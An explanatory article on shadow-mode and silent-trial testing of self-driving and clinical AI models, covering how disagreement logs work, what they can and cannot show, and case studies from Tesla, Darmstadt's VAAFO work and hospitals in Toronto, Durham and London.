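# Shadow-mode deployment of driving and clinical AI: what disagreement logs establish

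## What shadow mode is and what it records

Shadow mode tests an automated system in the setting where it may one day work, without letting it act. The system receives the same live inputs it would receive in service and works out what it would do, and a computer records that proposal. Meanwhile the incumbent, which may be a person or an older system, makes the decisions that take effect. Developers use the differences between the two sets of decisions to judge whether the new system is ready, whether it serves some groups of people worse than others, and whether its performance is slipping. Carmakers and hospitals both use the method, and air traffic engineers were using it under the same name by 1993.

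In a car running in shadow mode, a human drives through ordinary traffic while the driving software receives real sensor signals but has no connection to the actuators, the parts that steer, brake and accelerate. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes a version called virtual assessment of automation in field operation (VAAFO), in which a program compares the path the human drove with the path the software planned. When the two positions differ by more than a set threshold, the program passes the scene on for closer analysis. *EDGAR* (2023), a paper on a research car of that name, lists a "measurement driving" mode in which the sensors and computers run while every actuator interface stays electronically disconnected. The driving software can then run in what the paper calls ghost mode.

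In a silent trial, the clinical form of shadow mode, a model makes predictions about current patients that the people treating them do not see. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate which cases need surgery and which will clear up without treatment. From August to December 2020, the clinical team in Toronto managed its patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit, recorded the predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery.

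A diagnostic model can affect a patient only through what a clinician knows. Hiding its predictions from clinicians therefore serves the same purpose as disconnecting a driving model from the car's controls. If a prediction reaches staff on the ward, the model can influence care.

### Its place in the sequence

Developers usually start by testing a system on past data, for which the answers are already recorded. Shadow mode comes next, followed by an advisory phase in which people see the system's output but still make the decision. Under supervised action, the system acts and a person can overrule it, while independent action has no such person.

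*Accelerating health system innovation* describes the early steps of the staged process at Duke's health innovation institute. Developers train a model on past patients and, when they can, test it on a more recent group and on patients from community hospitals. A model that passes goes into the live record system in "silent mode". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also puts shadow mode second, because live cases bring the mix of patients, the variation in how staff take images and the working conditions that an archive may lack.

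Few systems go through all five stages. Kwong and colleagues built their tool to support clinicians, so it stops at the advisory stage. A self-driving car has to go further, and EDGAR has a mode for the next step, in which the software steers and brakes on public roads, within limits on speed and acceleration, while a safety driver can override it. Other systems skip a stage. In *Shadow mode deployments* (nlathia), a software engineer describes text classifiers that decided when to send customers an automatic answer. Nobody was going to review each decision before it took effect, so there was no advisory stage. The classifiers could be off, in shadow mode or on, and could be switched on for perhaps 5% of traffic at first, then gradually for more. The order of the stages is separate from the release gate, which is what a system has to achieve before it moves to the next stage.

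### One entry in the log

A full record of a single case has four parts:

- x, the situation, meaning the inputs available at the moment of decision
- a_h, the action the incumbent took
- a_s, the action the system proposed
- y, the outcome

For the car, x is the sensor data, a_h is the path the driver took, a_s is the path the system planned, and y is what happened over the following seconds. For the infant, x is the ultrasound images, a_h is the decision to operate or keep watching, a_s is the model's prediction of whether the kidney is obstructed, and y is what happened to the child afterward.

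The logged outcome followed from the incumbent's action, so it is written y(a_h). The counterfactual outcome, y(a_s), is what would have happened if someone had carried out the system's proposal. If a_s and a_h are the same action, the logged outcome is also y(a_s), but if they differ, y(a_s) never occurs and the log has no value for it.

Real records often contain less information than the notation suggests. The Toronto researchers defined an obstructed kidney as one that eventually led to surgery, according to the patient's chart, which makes y very nearly a copy of a_h. If the surgeons operated on a child who would have recovered anyway, that child counts as a true case of obstruction, and a model that advised waiting counts as wrong. Researchers can use such a record to measure how well a model predicts the surgeons' decisions, but not to show that the model is better than the surgeons.

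Other silent trials have no a_h. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital that predicted at admission how long each patient would stay. The researchers scored 1,052 stored predictions against the actual stays. Ward staff didn't have to predict length of stay, so there was no human forecast to compare with the model's. A disagreement requires two decisions on the same question, and a model that produces a probability needs a cut-off to turn it into a decision. Kwong and colleagues set their cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because they judged a missed obstruction especially harmful.

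The disagreement log is the part of the record in which the two actions lie further apart than some tolerance τ, or d(a_s, a_h) > τ, where d is a measure of the distance between actions. For a yes-or-no decision this simply means that one said yes and the other no. Every such case falls into one of four boxes:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | Both right: not in the log | Only the system wrong: in the log |
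| **Incumbent wrong** | Only the incumbent wrong: in the log | Both wrong: not in the log |

The bottom right-hand box holds the shared errors. If the surgeon and the model both miss the same obstructed kidney, they agree, so the disagreement log does not record the case.

This limits what anyone can calculate from the log alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers settle 30 yes-or-no disagreements and find the system right in 20 and the incumbent right in 10. The system then made ten fewer errors than the incumbent over the period, however many errors they shared, because each shared error adds one to both totals. But the system's own total could be 10 if they shared no errors or 110 if they shared 100, and the log would be the same. Once someone has established who was right in each disagreement, the log shows which of the two made fewer errors over the period, but not the error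 rate of either.

When more than two actions are possible, a logged disagreement doesn't always mean that exactly one action was wrong. Two drivers can safely pass a parked van on different lines, and the log records the case although neither made a mistake. Two wrong actions can also differ from each other, and the log records those cases too.

### Denver, 1993

An early trial described as "shadow mode" had most of these features on a small scale. *Denver TMA Assessment* (Harwood and Sanford, 1993), a report for NASA, describes a test of the Traffic Management Advisor, software that displayed approaching aircraft on timelines and load graphs. When a rush of arrivals built up, a coordinator at the Denver en-route centre had to decide when to start metering, which means holding arrivals to a timed schedule. One coordinator made that decision using the existing list display, and it took effect.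 A colleague using the new display also decided when to start metering, but "in a shadow mode". Two observers recorded both decisions. The shadow decision came from a person using a new tool, whereas in a modern trial it would usually come from the software itself.

The assessment team had determined beforehand that individual coordinators could differ by about five minutes, so they treated any difference of up to five minutes as a match. Eight of the observed rushes required metering, and the two start times differed by more than five minutes in only one of them. A disagreement log with τ set at five minutes would have contained one entry.

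In the complete record, times chosen with the new display were 2.25 minutes earlier on average. Harwood and Sanford suggested this was probably because the graph plotted the number of aircraft in each interval at the start of the interval, so demand seemed to reach the limit slightly too soon. Most of the differences produced by this systematic quirk of the display were too small to cross the threshold. The trial also only compared decisions with other decisions, so it did not establish which start time was better for the traffic.

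Two years later, Denery and Erzberger (1995) described in *The Center-TRACON Automation System* how NASA used shadow mode on live traffic to develop a related tool that advised controllers on landing order and runways. The developers designed, simulated and tested the tool in parallel, but delayed operational use until they had resolved the design problems found in simulation and shadow mode.

Software engineers kept the term "shadow mode", as did Tesla for its customers' cars. Medicine has at least four names for it: silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, 2025). Driving research also uses "silent", as in the title of a Darmstadt doctoral thesis on VAAFO, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021). Air traffic control has meanwhile returned to the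 idea to test AI. Aerospace America reported that NATS, the British air traffic service, and its research partners planned "shadow mode live trials" for 2026. An AI agent would receive live traffic data and send instructions to simulated aircraft, so that it could be compared with the human controllers.

### Three things that are not shadow mode

Some engineers use "shadow driving" for nearly the reverse of shadow mode. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, applies it to supervised action, in which a test driver lets go of the wheel and cedes control to the system. DeKort objects that this relies on the human reacting fast enough to prevent harm. This is a serious worry when the system steers, but it doesn't apply to shadow mode, where the software can't move the wheel. The two arrangements also leave opposite gaps in the data. When the system drives, the record contains y(a_s)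 but lacks the action the human would have taken, except where the human took over.

The Denver report also shows how an advisory phase differs from shadow mode, because the same software ran both ways at two facilities. At the approach control facility, coordinators consulted the display while doing their real work. One of them noticed propeller aircraft and jets building up together on one route, called the en-route centre and suggested sending the propeller aircraft to a different runway. He said he could not have made that decision without the tool. This is better evidence that the tool is useful than the shadow sessions could provide, but it cannot be used to compare human and tool, because a_h now depends on the tool. If the two agree, the person may simply have followed the screen.

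"Shadow AI" usually means staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved, as when a doctor pastes notes into a public chatbot. The tool is hidden from management, but unlike in shadow mode, its output reaches the work, and usually nobody keeps a record that would allow a comparison.

### What the method buys and what it gives up

Shadow mode tests a model on live inputs at little risk, and the Toronto trial shows how useful that can be. On a random fifth of the original data, Kwong and colleagues' model had scored 0.90 on a measure of how reliably it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the first silent trial it scored 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it labelled every kidney obstructed. Much of the problem came from the file format of the images, a fault that the original test could not have exposed. The fault came to light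 before any clinician had seen a prediction.

*DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models inside a hospital's record system, describes another fault of this kind. Researchers assembling past cases sometimes exclude patients on the basis of facts that nobody knew when the prediction was due. The resulting test doesn't reveal the fault, but live running does, because those patients turn up and the model has to make predictions for them. For the customer-service classifiers, the benefit of shadow mode was mostly faster evaluation. The team checked a sample of the logged decisions by hand and had accuracy figures on current messages within days.

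Shadow mode cannot show what effects the system would have if it were in control. Weber and colleagues describe a false alarm caused by this limit. The human driver and the software receive the same view of the road and choose differently. When a program simulates the software's choice against the recording, another car keeps to its recorded path and the two collide. On a real road, the other driver would have had a chance to react. The program marks the software as dangerous, and someone has to remove the case by hand. The program could just as easily miss a danger, such as a manoeuvre that looks harmless against the recording but would have startled a real driver into braking. Open-loop testing has this weakness because it scores proposals against events that the proposals cannot change. Closed-loop testing lets the surrounding traffic respond, but the response is only as good as the simulated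 drivers.

The same gap exists outside driving. *DEPLOYR* describes the final test of a medical model as the causal effect of using it on a clinical or operational outcome, which accuracy on live patients does not measure. The classifier team made the same distinction. Shadow mode could show them whether the automatic answers were right, but they had to start sending the answers to find out whether customers who received them would stop asking for a human.

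## Running a driving system in shadow

Driving software reads its sensors many times a second, each time estimating where the car is and what surrounds it, and planning a path for the next few seconds. A system in control would send the start of that path to the steering, brakes and motor. In shadow mode, the software stores the path in memory instead while a human drives, and the next cycle starts from wherever the human has taken the car.

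On the research car in *EDGAR*, engineers can use shadow mode to test the same hardware and software that will later steer the car, at up to 130 km/h on test sites. These tests can reveal problems such as a badly mounted camera or a slow cable, which would not affect a copy of the software on an office computer.

### Scoring a plan the car did not follow

The computer can score a plan only after the driver has driven that stretch of road. If each plan covers three seconds and the software produces ten plans a second, the computer holds each plan for three seconds and has about 30 waiting at any moment. When the three seconds are up, it compares the planned positions with the positions the car reached. Let p_s be the planned position, p_h the position the human reached and H the duration of the plan. The gap for a cycle starting at time t is the largest distance between p_s(t + h) and p_h(t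 + h) for any h from 0 to H. A gap larger than the tolerance τ counts as a disagreement.

Restarting from the car's real position keeps this comparison fair, because the human and the software respond to the same scene each time. Without the restart, the software would soon be planning from a different position on the road, with no camera there to supply its view.

But the restart also hides errors that build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software drifts toward the kerb at 10 centimetres a second and never corrects itself. Over a three-second plan, the gap reaches only 30 centimetres. With a tolerance of 50 centimetres, no cycle counts as a disagreement, yet if the software were in control, the car would be two metres off its line after 20 seconds.

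The driver's earlier choices also determine which situations the software has to plan for. If the driver slows well before a blind bend, the software plans the bend from the driver's speed. The log may contain a disagreement about when to slow down, but nobody learns how the software would have handled the bend at the speed it had planned.

### What stays on the car and what leaves it

A car cannot store all its sensor data, let alone send it, so it usually keeps a rolling recording in which new data soon overwrites old. When a trigger fires, the computer saves the recording from around that moment, along with the software's plan and the driver's steering and pedal inputs. The car uploads the clip once it has a suitable connection.

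Figures that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave in a 2021 talk suggest that a company can keep very little of the driving a large fleet records. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the dataset behind a new version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, contained one million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes. That is 1.5 gigabytes a clip, or 540 gigabytes for an hour of driving. The whole set covers just under 2,800 hours, which 10,000 cars would drive in 17 minutes. Nearly all other recordings have to be discarded, and the people who write the triggers for saving clips choose what to keep, which biases the sample.

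Computing power is another limit. The shadow software may share a processor with active functions, such as emergency braking, which must take priority. If a new model needs more processing power than remains, it must run slowly or in a reduced form, so the log records the behavior of a different version from the one the developers plan to release. Tesla partly addressed this problem by installing the hardware early. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that new cars would carry a computer with 40 times the processing power of the previous one, before regulators had allowed the self-driving functions it was meant for.

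Street video also raises privacy problems. It shows the faces, number plates and homes of people who never agreed to take part, and a series of clips can reveal where a driver lives. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) mentions federated learning as an alternative to training in a data centre. Each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model, so the video can stay in the car. This works better for training than for safety evidence, because reviewers usually need to see the recording to judge which side of a disagreement was right.

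### What Tesla said the data would show

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the new self-driving hardware would first run in shadow mode, with the cars recording when the software would have acted. After a crash, Tesla could check whether the software would have avoided it. Tesla also planned to look for crashes the software would have caused. Musk expected the data to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars", according to *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), and thought regulators would then be comfortable approving the system.

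According to a narrower account on the news site Teslarati, the cars would log only the moments when Autopilot would have acted. Such a log would miss every case in which the driver braked and the software would not have. Those cases matter most for safety, and Tesla would need them to count false negatives as well as false positives, which it said it aimed to do.

The software's accident rate is hard to estimate from a shadow log. Let C be the number of crashes the human drivers had, A the number of those the software would have avoided, and N the number of new crashes it would have caused. The software's total would have been C − A + N, but only C can be counted directly. Engineers can estimate A by reviewing the real crashes, although software in control might have kept a longer gap or taken another lane well before the danger arose. They have no crashes to review for N, because the situations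 in which the software would have caused one are scattered through all the driving that ended safely.

Tesla's later figures show roughly how large that search would be. *Article 39*, the company's collection of safety evidence for European regulators, includes collision counts for North America from January to October 2025. For people driving Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, the counts add up to 12,668 major collisions in about 25 billion miles, or one every two million miles. If shadow software had been running in all those cars, engineers could have estimated A from the 12,668 crashes, but they would have had to search 25 billion miles to estimate N.

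### Shadow mode as a source of training data

By April 2019, when it held its Autonomy Day event for investors, Tesla was presenting shadow mode largely as a way to improve the software. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) recounts Karpathy's explanation of how Tesla finds inaccuracies, uses them in training and then runs the system in shadow mode. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports Musk saying that the neural network was watching and learning both when Autopilot was on and when it was off. The cars supply examples, but Tesla retrains the network centrally and sends the new version to the cars as an update, so the network in a customer's car does not change as the car drives.

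One of Karpathy's examples was a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla's cars sent back clips of cut-ins, which a program could label automatically because each clip showed what the other car went on to do. Tesla trained the network on these clips, ran it in shadow mode and collected clips of its mistakes, both the cut-ins it missed and the ones it predicted that didn't happen. Tesla then used the clips of mistakes in the next round of training.

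Shadow mode is well suited to testing predictions about whether another car will move over. Nobody acts on the prediction, so it cannot affect what the other car does, and the recording shows whether it was right. When the system proposes braking and the driver did not brake, the recording does not show what would have happened if the car had braked.

According to Dynamically Typed, the dataset in the 2021 talk went through this loop seven times and ended up with six billion labelled objects. Such a record is useful for training but is poor evidence of safety. Each round produced a new network, so the mistakes from the first round came from a version that later rounds replaced. The clips also came from a search for problems, so the share of errors among them is not the error rate on the road. To measure safety, engineers would have to freeze one version, sample its proposals by a rule chosen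 in advance, and keep those cases out of training.

Tesla keeps training-data collection separate from validation in its European test programme. It reports that trained operators drove about 1.95 million miles by hand to collect training data, while its self-driving software covered about 994,000 miles in validation drives.

In other cases the driver's behaviour supplies the label. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* describes shadow mode as building training signals from the real surroundings and human drivers' decisions, and Tesla says its network learns to imitate good, safe human driving. If training rewards a system for matching drivers, a fall in disagreements mainly shows that it imitates them better. It may also have become a safer driver, but it may have learned some of the drivers' mistakes, which would be shared errors.

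### The evidence that went to regulators

Tesla sought approval in Europe for FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches. The main comparison in its published case, *Article 39*, is between Teslas driven by FSD and Teslas driven by people, and the case does not rest on shadow mode. In North America in 2025, the rate of major collisions on highways was 45% lower with FSD than in manually driven cars with active safety features. On other types of road it was 40 to 69% lower.

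In 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised a European approval valid in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a similar comparison, between test cars that had driven in Europe with FSD and recent Teslas without it. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself. The document does not mention shadow mode.

Unlike a shadow log, this evidence comes from driving in which FSD's actions had real consequences. But the two groups of cars were not in the same place at the same time. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and that its fleet-wide studies do not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or scene complexity. If people use FSD mostly on easy stretches, it will look safer than it is. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, also objects that the figures compare a human using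 FSD with a human alone, and that the drivers using FSD prevent an unknown number of crashes.

A shadow comparison would avoid both problems because it takes the driver's and the software's decisions from the same car at the same moment, and no driver corrects the software's proposal before the computer records it. Tesla does not appear to have published such a comparison. It has given the size of a training set and the number of rounds used to build it, but apparently not how often its software disagreed with drivers or how often each was right.

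Private documents may contain more. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked to keep its European safety file sealed. The figures outsiders have seen are disputed. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Reuters review found that researchers considered the safety figures Tesla had presented to Swedish and Dutch regulators misleading. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics.

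### Letting a virtual car drive on

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers in Darmstadt, proposed the virtual assessment method VAAFO to avoid the "approval trap", their term for the impractical number of miles needed to prove a self-driving car safe by distance alone. The software under test drives a virtual car while a human drives the real one. A simulator builds the virtual car's surroundings from the real car's sensor data and moves the virtual car along the path the software chooses. A program can then check whether the virtual car comes close to hitting anything, which is more informative than the distance between the two cars' paths.

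A virtual car can continue from its own last position for a while before it is reset to the real car's position, which gives a slow drift toward the kerb time to show. But the longer it continues, the more the simulator has to estimate. If the virtual car pulls out to pass a van, its cameras should show the road ahead of the van, but the real cameras are still behind it. The recorded traffic also does not react to the virtual car.

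Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021), in *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations*, addressed the uncertainty in judging safety this way. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, proposed a VAAFO method that assesses safety online, meaning while the car is driving. That would help with the bandwidth problem, since the car would need to upload only the scenes that look dangerous.

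Silent testing can also examine one part of the software by itself. Wang's research page, *Verification and validation*, describes a case study on a program that detects lane markings, as well as demonstrations on whole systems in urban and highway scenarios. Testing lane detection does not require simulating a path the car did not take, because the markings are in the same place whatever the car does. But the driver's actions are a poor guide to whether the program has located the markings correctly, so the test needs another reference, perhaps a detailed map or the view from closer up a second later. The demonstrations show that the method can be applied to complete driving systems, but they do not establish an error rate for any particular car.

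A different design, the Shadow System, compares commands and does not need to simulate the other path. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) describes the system as capturing the human's control commands separately from the vehicle's. Within a defined safety range, the two can issue commands without affecting each other, and the human can take over at any time. Engineers can use differences between the commands to find critical scenarios.

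This seems to allow the automated system to drive while the car records what the human does with the wheel and pedals. If so, the human is the one running in shadow, and the record contains the human actions that are normally missing when software drives. It is less clear how far engineers could trust those actions. People steer partly by feeling how the car responds, so a driver whose wheel has no effect will soon react to the lack of response, and their actions will no longer be a good guide to how they would have driven.

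### Disagreements and disengagements

A disengagement happens when a system that is driving the car hands control back to a person, or when the person takes it. For years, California has collected disengagement counts from companies testing self-driving cars on its roads. A disengagement can closely resemble a shadow disagreement, since in both cases the human and the software disagree.

Suppose the software fails to detect a red light. In shadow mode, the driver brakes as usual, the computer records that the software planned to continue, and the mistake puts nobody in danger. If the software is driving instead, the car heads for the junction until the safety driver brakes. The disengagement record shows what the software did up to that point and how other traffic responded. Neither record shows what would have happened if nobody had braked.

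A computer logs a shadow disagreement whenever the gap is large enough, even if the driver noticed nothing, but most disengagements depend on someone deciding to step in. A nervous supervisor will therefore produce more disengagements than a relaxed one with the same software. The 43 drivers in Popa's report are an extreme case. A sleeping driver never steps in, however badly the car is driving, so a low count from such a car would not show that the software drives well.

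Electrek noted that Tesla had announced more than a million kilometres of European test driving without sharing disengagement data. *Article 39* provides some of that data, from repeated drives on fixed routes in six cities. Each traffic light, crosswalk or other feature on a route counted as a test, and FSD failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or within the law. It passed about 99% of more than 230,000 tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

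The same results look less impressive per drive, with 2,267 failed tests in 611 drives, or nearly four in each drive of roughly an hour to an hour and a half. This is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, because Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and one intervention may have counted as several failures. Tesla also left out disengagements outside the predefined tests.

A shadow run on those routes would have given a different count again, because it would have included harmless differences in speed or position that no safety driver would bother to correct. It could also have recorded moments when the human made a mistake and the software had the better plan. Tesla's tests could not record those moments, because they count a failure when the safety driver's intervention is judged necessary and do not score the driver's own decisions.

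## Running a clinical system silently

A silent trial in a hospital works much like a shadow drive, but the outcomes take days or months to arrive, and many people fill in the records at different times. The researchers freeze one version of the model and connect it to the live record system. The model makes each prediction at the moment when staff would use it after deployment. The researchers store the predictions where the clinical team cannot see them and collect the outcomes later.

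*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, recommends locking the model before the silent trial, for the same reason engineers would freeze driving software before measuring its safety. The lock should also cover the data-preparation code and the score cut-off for alerts, because changing either can alter the alerts as much as changing the model.

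Connecting the model to the records can take a lot of work. At Duke, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, developers found 14 different names in the record system for measurements related to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. A model that read only one of those names would treat many tested patients as untested. After Duke's data checks, developers removed or transformed an average of 23 data elements per project.

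Intensive care adds the problem of speed. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a silent-trial protocol for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model estimates a child's risk of deteriorating from signals streamed from the bedside, which can arrive late, out of order or not at all. To test the connection, the researchers replay old recordings through the live system and check that its output matches that of an existing version of the program. They also log every system failure, because an accurate model can't help if it is offline when a child deteriorates.

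### Why live records differ from archived ones

An archive usually holds the finished version of a patient's record. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 8:00, the laboratory reports the result at 11:00 and a technician corrects it at 15:00. The archive may show only the corrected value, filed under 8:00. In a test on past data, a model making a prediction for 9:00 can use that value, even though the field would still be empty at 9:00 on a live ward.

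The archived test has leaked information from the future. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) defines data leakage more generally, as information from the validation data reaching the model, which makes it look better than it is. To prevent leakage from the future, developers need to know both when each event happened and when its value became available in the record. A prediction made at time t may use only values that were available by t. Many archives keep only the time of the event, so developers have to guess when the value became available.

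A silent trial exposes this kind of leak only if the model runs at the real moment of use. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* page describes silent mode as running on "live or near-live data", and the difference can matter. If a team runs the model each night on that day's records, many late results will have arrived and staff will have corrected some mistakes. The team should also save the inputs used for each prediction, because the record may no longer contain those values when someone investigates a strange prediction a month later.

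Outcomes can be hard to collect even after a long wait. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained their model on cardiopulmonary arrests, but children also deteriorate in other ways that nobody labels in the record. An apparent false alarm may also have been a real danger that staff noticed and averted. Under the protocol, medical trainees therefore assess children at the bedside. A trainee scans a code on the bed, records a risk category from their own examination and only then sees the model's estimate. The trainees work in the unit but are not responsible for the patients' care while taking part. With about 200 admissions a month, the six-month trial could cover up to 1,200 children.

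### Great Ormond Street

The silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, needed a simpler outcome, length of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services from January to June 2024. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified stays as short (one to three days) or long (four days or more). The researchers grouped the results by month.

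| | Archived test | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 302 | 1,052 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 77.6% |
| Short stays identified | 79% | 70.4% |
| Long stays identified | 91% | 81.8% |
| "Short" predictions that were right | 80% | 71.4% |
| "Long" predictions that were right | 90% | 82.2% |

The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% in the archived test to 22% in the silent trial, though the researchers describe the two results as consistent. (They give the silent accuracy as 76.6% in one place, but 77.6% fits their other figures.) A change in the mix of patients explains little of the increase. Long stays made up 73% of the archived test and, as the reported figures imply, about 63% of the silent trial. If the model had identified 79% of short stays and 91% of long ones, as it did in the archived test, its accuracy with the new mix would have been about 87%.

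The timing of the data is a more likely cause, although the researchers did not isolate one. They trained the model on everything recorded on the first day of each stay, but it made its live predictions on admission, when much of that information did not yet exist. They also assumed that staff knew the initial diagnosis codes on day one, because children often arrive at this hospital by referral with a diagnosis already made. That seems reasonable for a heart defect, but elsewhere in the study the researchers used diagnosis codes to identify complications, including sepsis and problems after procedures. If any of those codes were in the day-one data, the model's inputs in the archived test included information from later in the stay.

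The monthly groups ranged from 142 to 218 admissions, small enough that chance alone typically moves accuracy by about three percentage points in either direction. The reported spread was about two points, so the model's performance looks steady, but a real decline of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The silent trial included no human forecasts, so the paper's claim that its model outperformed clinicians comes from a separate exercise. Six clinicians predicted the length of stay for 50 archived cases, using first-day data. The researchers compared their answers with those of a different model, a language model trained on medical text.

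Comparing the forecasts with a rule that predicts a long stay for every child gives some idea of how useful they were. In the silent trial, the rule would have been right about 63% of the time, and the model was right about 15 percentage points more often. The model's advantage was about the same in the archived test, where the rule would have been right 73% of the time.

### What a silent trial should cover

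Duke's developers call their sequence of tests a stage-gate process because a model has to pass each set before moving on to the next. Clinical experts first choose the outcome to measure, and the team sets targets relative to current practice. In the tests on past patients, developers measure accuracy as well as workload and cost, including the number of alerts per shift, the time staff need to assess each alert, and the cost of a false alarm or a missed case.

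While a model runs silently, Duke's designers finish the screens and working procedures that staff will use. A few clinical leaders see the results after a delay and judge whether the threshold for "high risk" makes sense. This lets people who know the ward examine real cases while limiting the chance that the output will affect treatment.

Duke also includes silent testing in its wider oversight of clinical algorithms. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) lists silent evaluation as one of four phases in that system. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), the checkpoints between phases act as stop points, and the system covered 52 models when Duke's team published the framework.

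The number of alerts depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, a hospital has 200 patients on a given day, four of whom will deteriorate. At a low threshold, the model catches three of them and also flags 10% of the other patients, so staff receive about 23 alerts, 20 of them false. At a higher threshold, it catches two and flags 2% of the others, so staff receive about six alerts, four of them false. Researchers can run this calculation on archived patients, but a silent trial also includes the live data faults and repeat alerts that staff would face. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends setting an alert budget before deployment, such as a maximum per clinician per shift. The team can then reject a threshold that exceeds the budget before staff have to answer any alerts.

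The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to cover local performance, the choice of risk thresholds, data security, how the tool fits into daily work, fairness between local groups of patients, and patient involvement, as well as accuracy. Adelaide University adds legal, economic and environmental questions, and says the group prefers the term "translational trial" for this broader test. In McCradden's experience at the Toronto children's hospital, the silent trial is an "algorithm graveyard", where models that looked promising turn out not to work.

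A team running a model silently can calculate how many alerts to expect and compare the model's accuracy across groups, provided the hospital records which group each patient belongs to. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned comparisons by age and by first language. Workflow is harder to test, because the staff who would use the tool cannot see it. Duke's delayed viewings and Toronto's bedside trainees partly solve this problem. They can show whether a clinician understands the screen or thinks the alert came early enough to be useful, but not how a busy nurse would respond to it on a night shift.

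### Guidance in 2026

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (February 2026) reported that no formal guidelines existed for running silent trials in hospitals. A review by researchers there had found that teams ran these trials in widely different ways, and that some used accuracy measures that had little clinical use. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covered models that predict deterioration in adult hospital patients, found silent evaluations lasting from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months.

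The situation had changed little by July, when El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) called this middle phase of testing "conceptually unsettled" in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Only 18 studies met their criteria for evidence on clinical AI after development, and only some of those were silent evaluations.

Researchers can use related guidelines in the meantime. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, November 2026) points to TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI for developing and validating a model, including during silent deployment. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical use, and SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover randomized trials. Reporting guidelines improve what researchers write down, but they do not specify how long a hospital should run the model or who may open the log.

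Poursoltan and colleagues also list what to measure in a silent deployment, including alert volume, differences between groups, and calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. If the results are poor, the hospital can recalibrate the model, change its threshold or the patients it covers, run more local tests, or delay using it.

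CANAIRI is developing more specific guidance through a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they agree or their disagreements become clear. Health AI Partnership's event announcement, *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, describes early findings from the study and a planned toolkit for hospitals. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory.

### When a hidden warning looks right

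Hiding a warning that a patient is about to have a cardiac arrest is more troubling than hiding a forecast of a long stay, which is unlikely to harm a child. A researcher might see in the log that the model has given a patient a very high risk score, and that the latest blood results seem to support it, but that nobody on the ward has acted. If the protocol requires strict blinding, the researcher is not allowed to tell the ward.

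The best reason to run a model silently is that nobody yet knows whether its warnings are worth acting on. Ethicists call genuine uncertainty about which option is better for patients equipoise, and the trial is meant to resolve it. A convincing warning can still be wrong, and acting on it could lead to needless drugs or take a nurse away from someone sicker. If the Toronto kidney researchers had passed on their model's early warnings, they would have reported an obstruction in every infant. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have received without it.

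Strict blinding also protects the data by keeping predictions from influencing treatment. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss performative prediction, in which a prediction prompts treatment that changes the predicted outcome. If the treatment prevents that outcome, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

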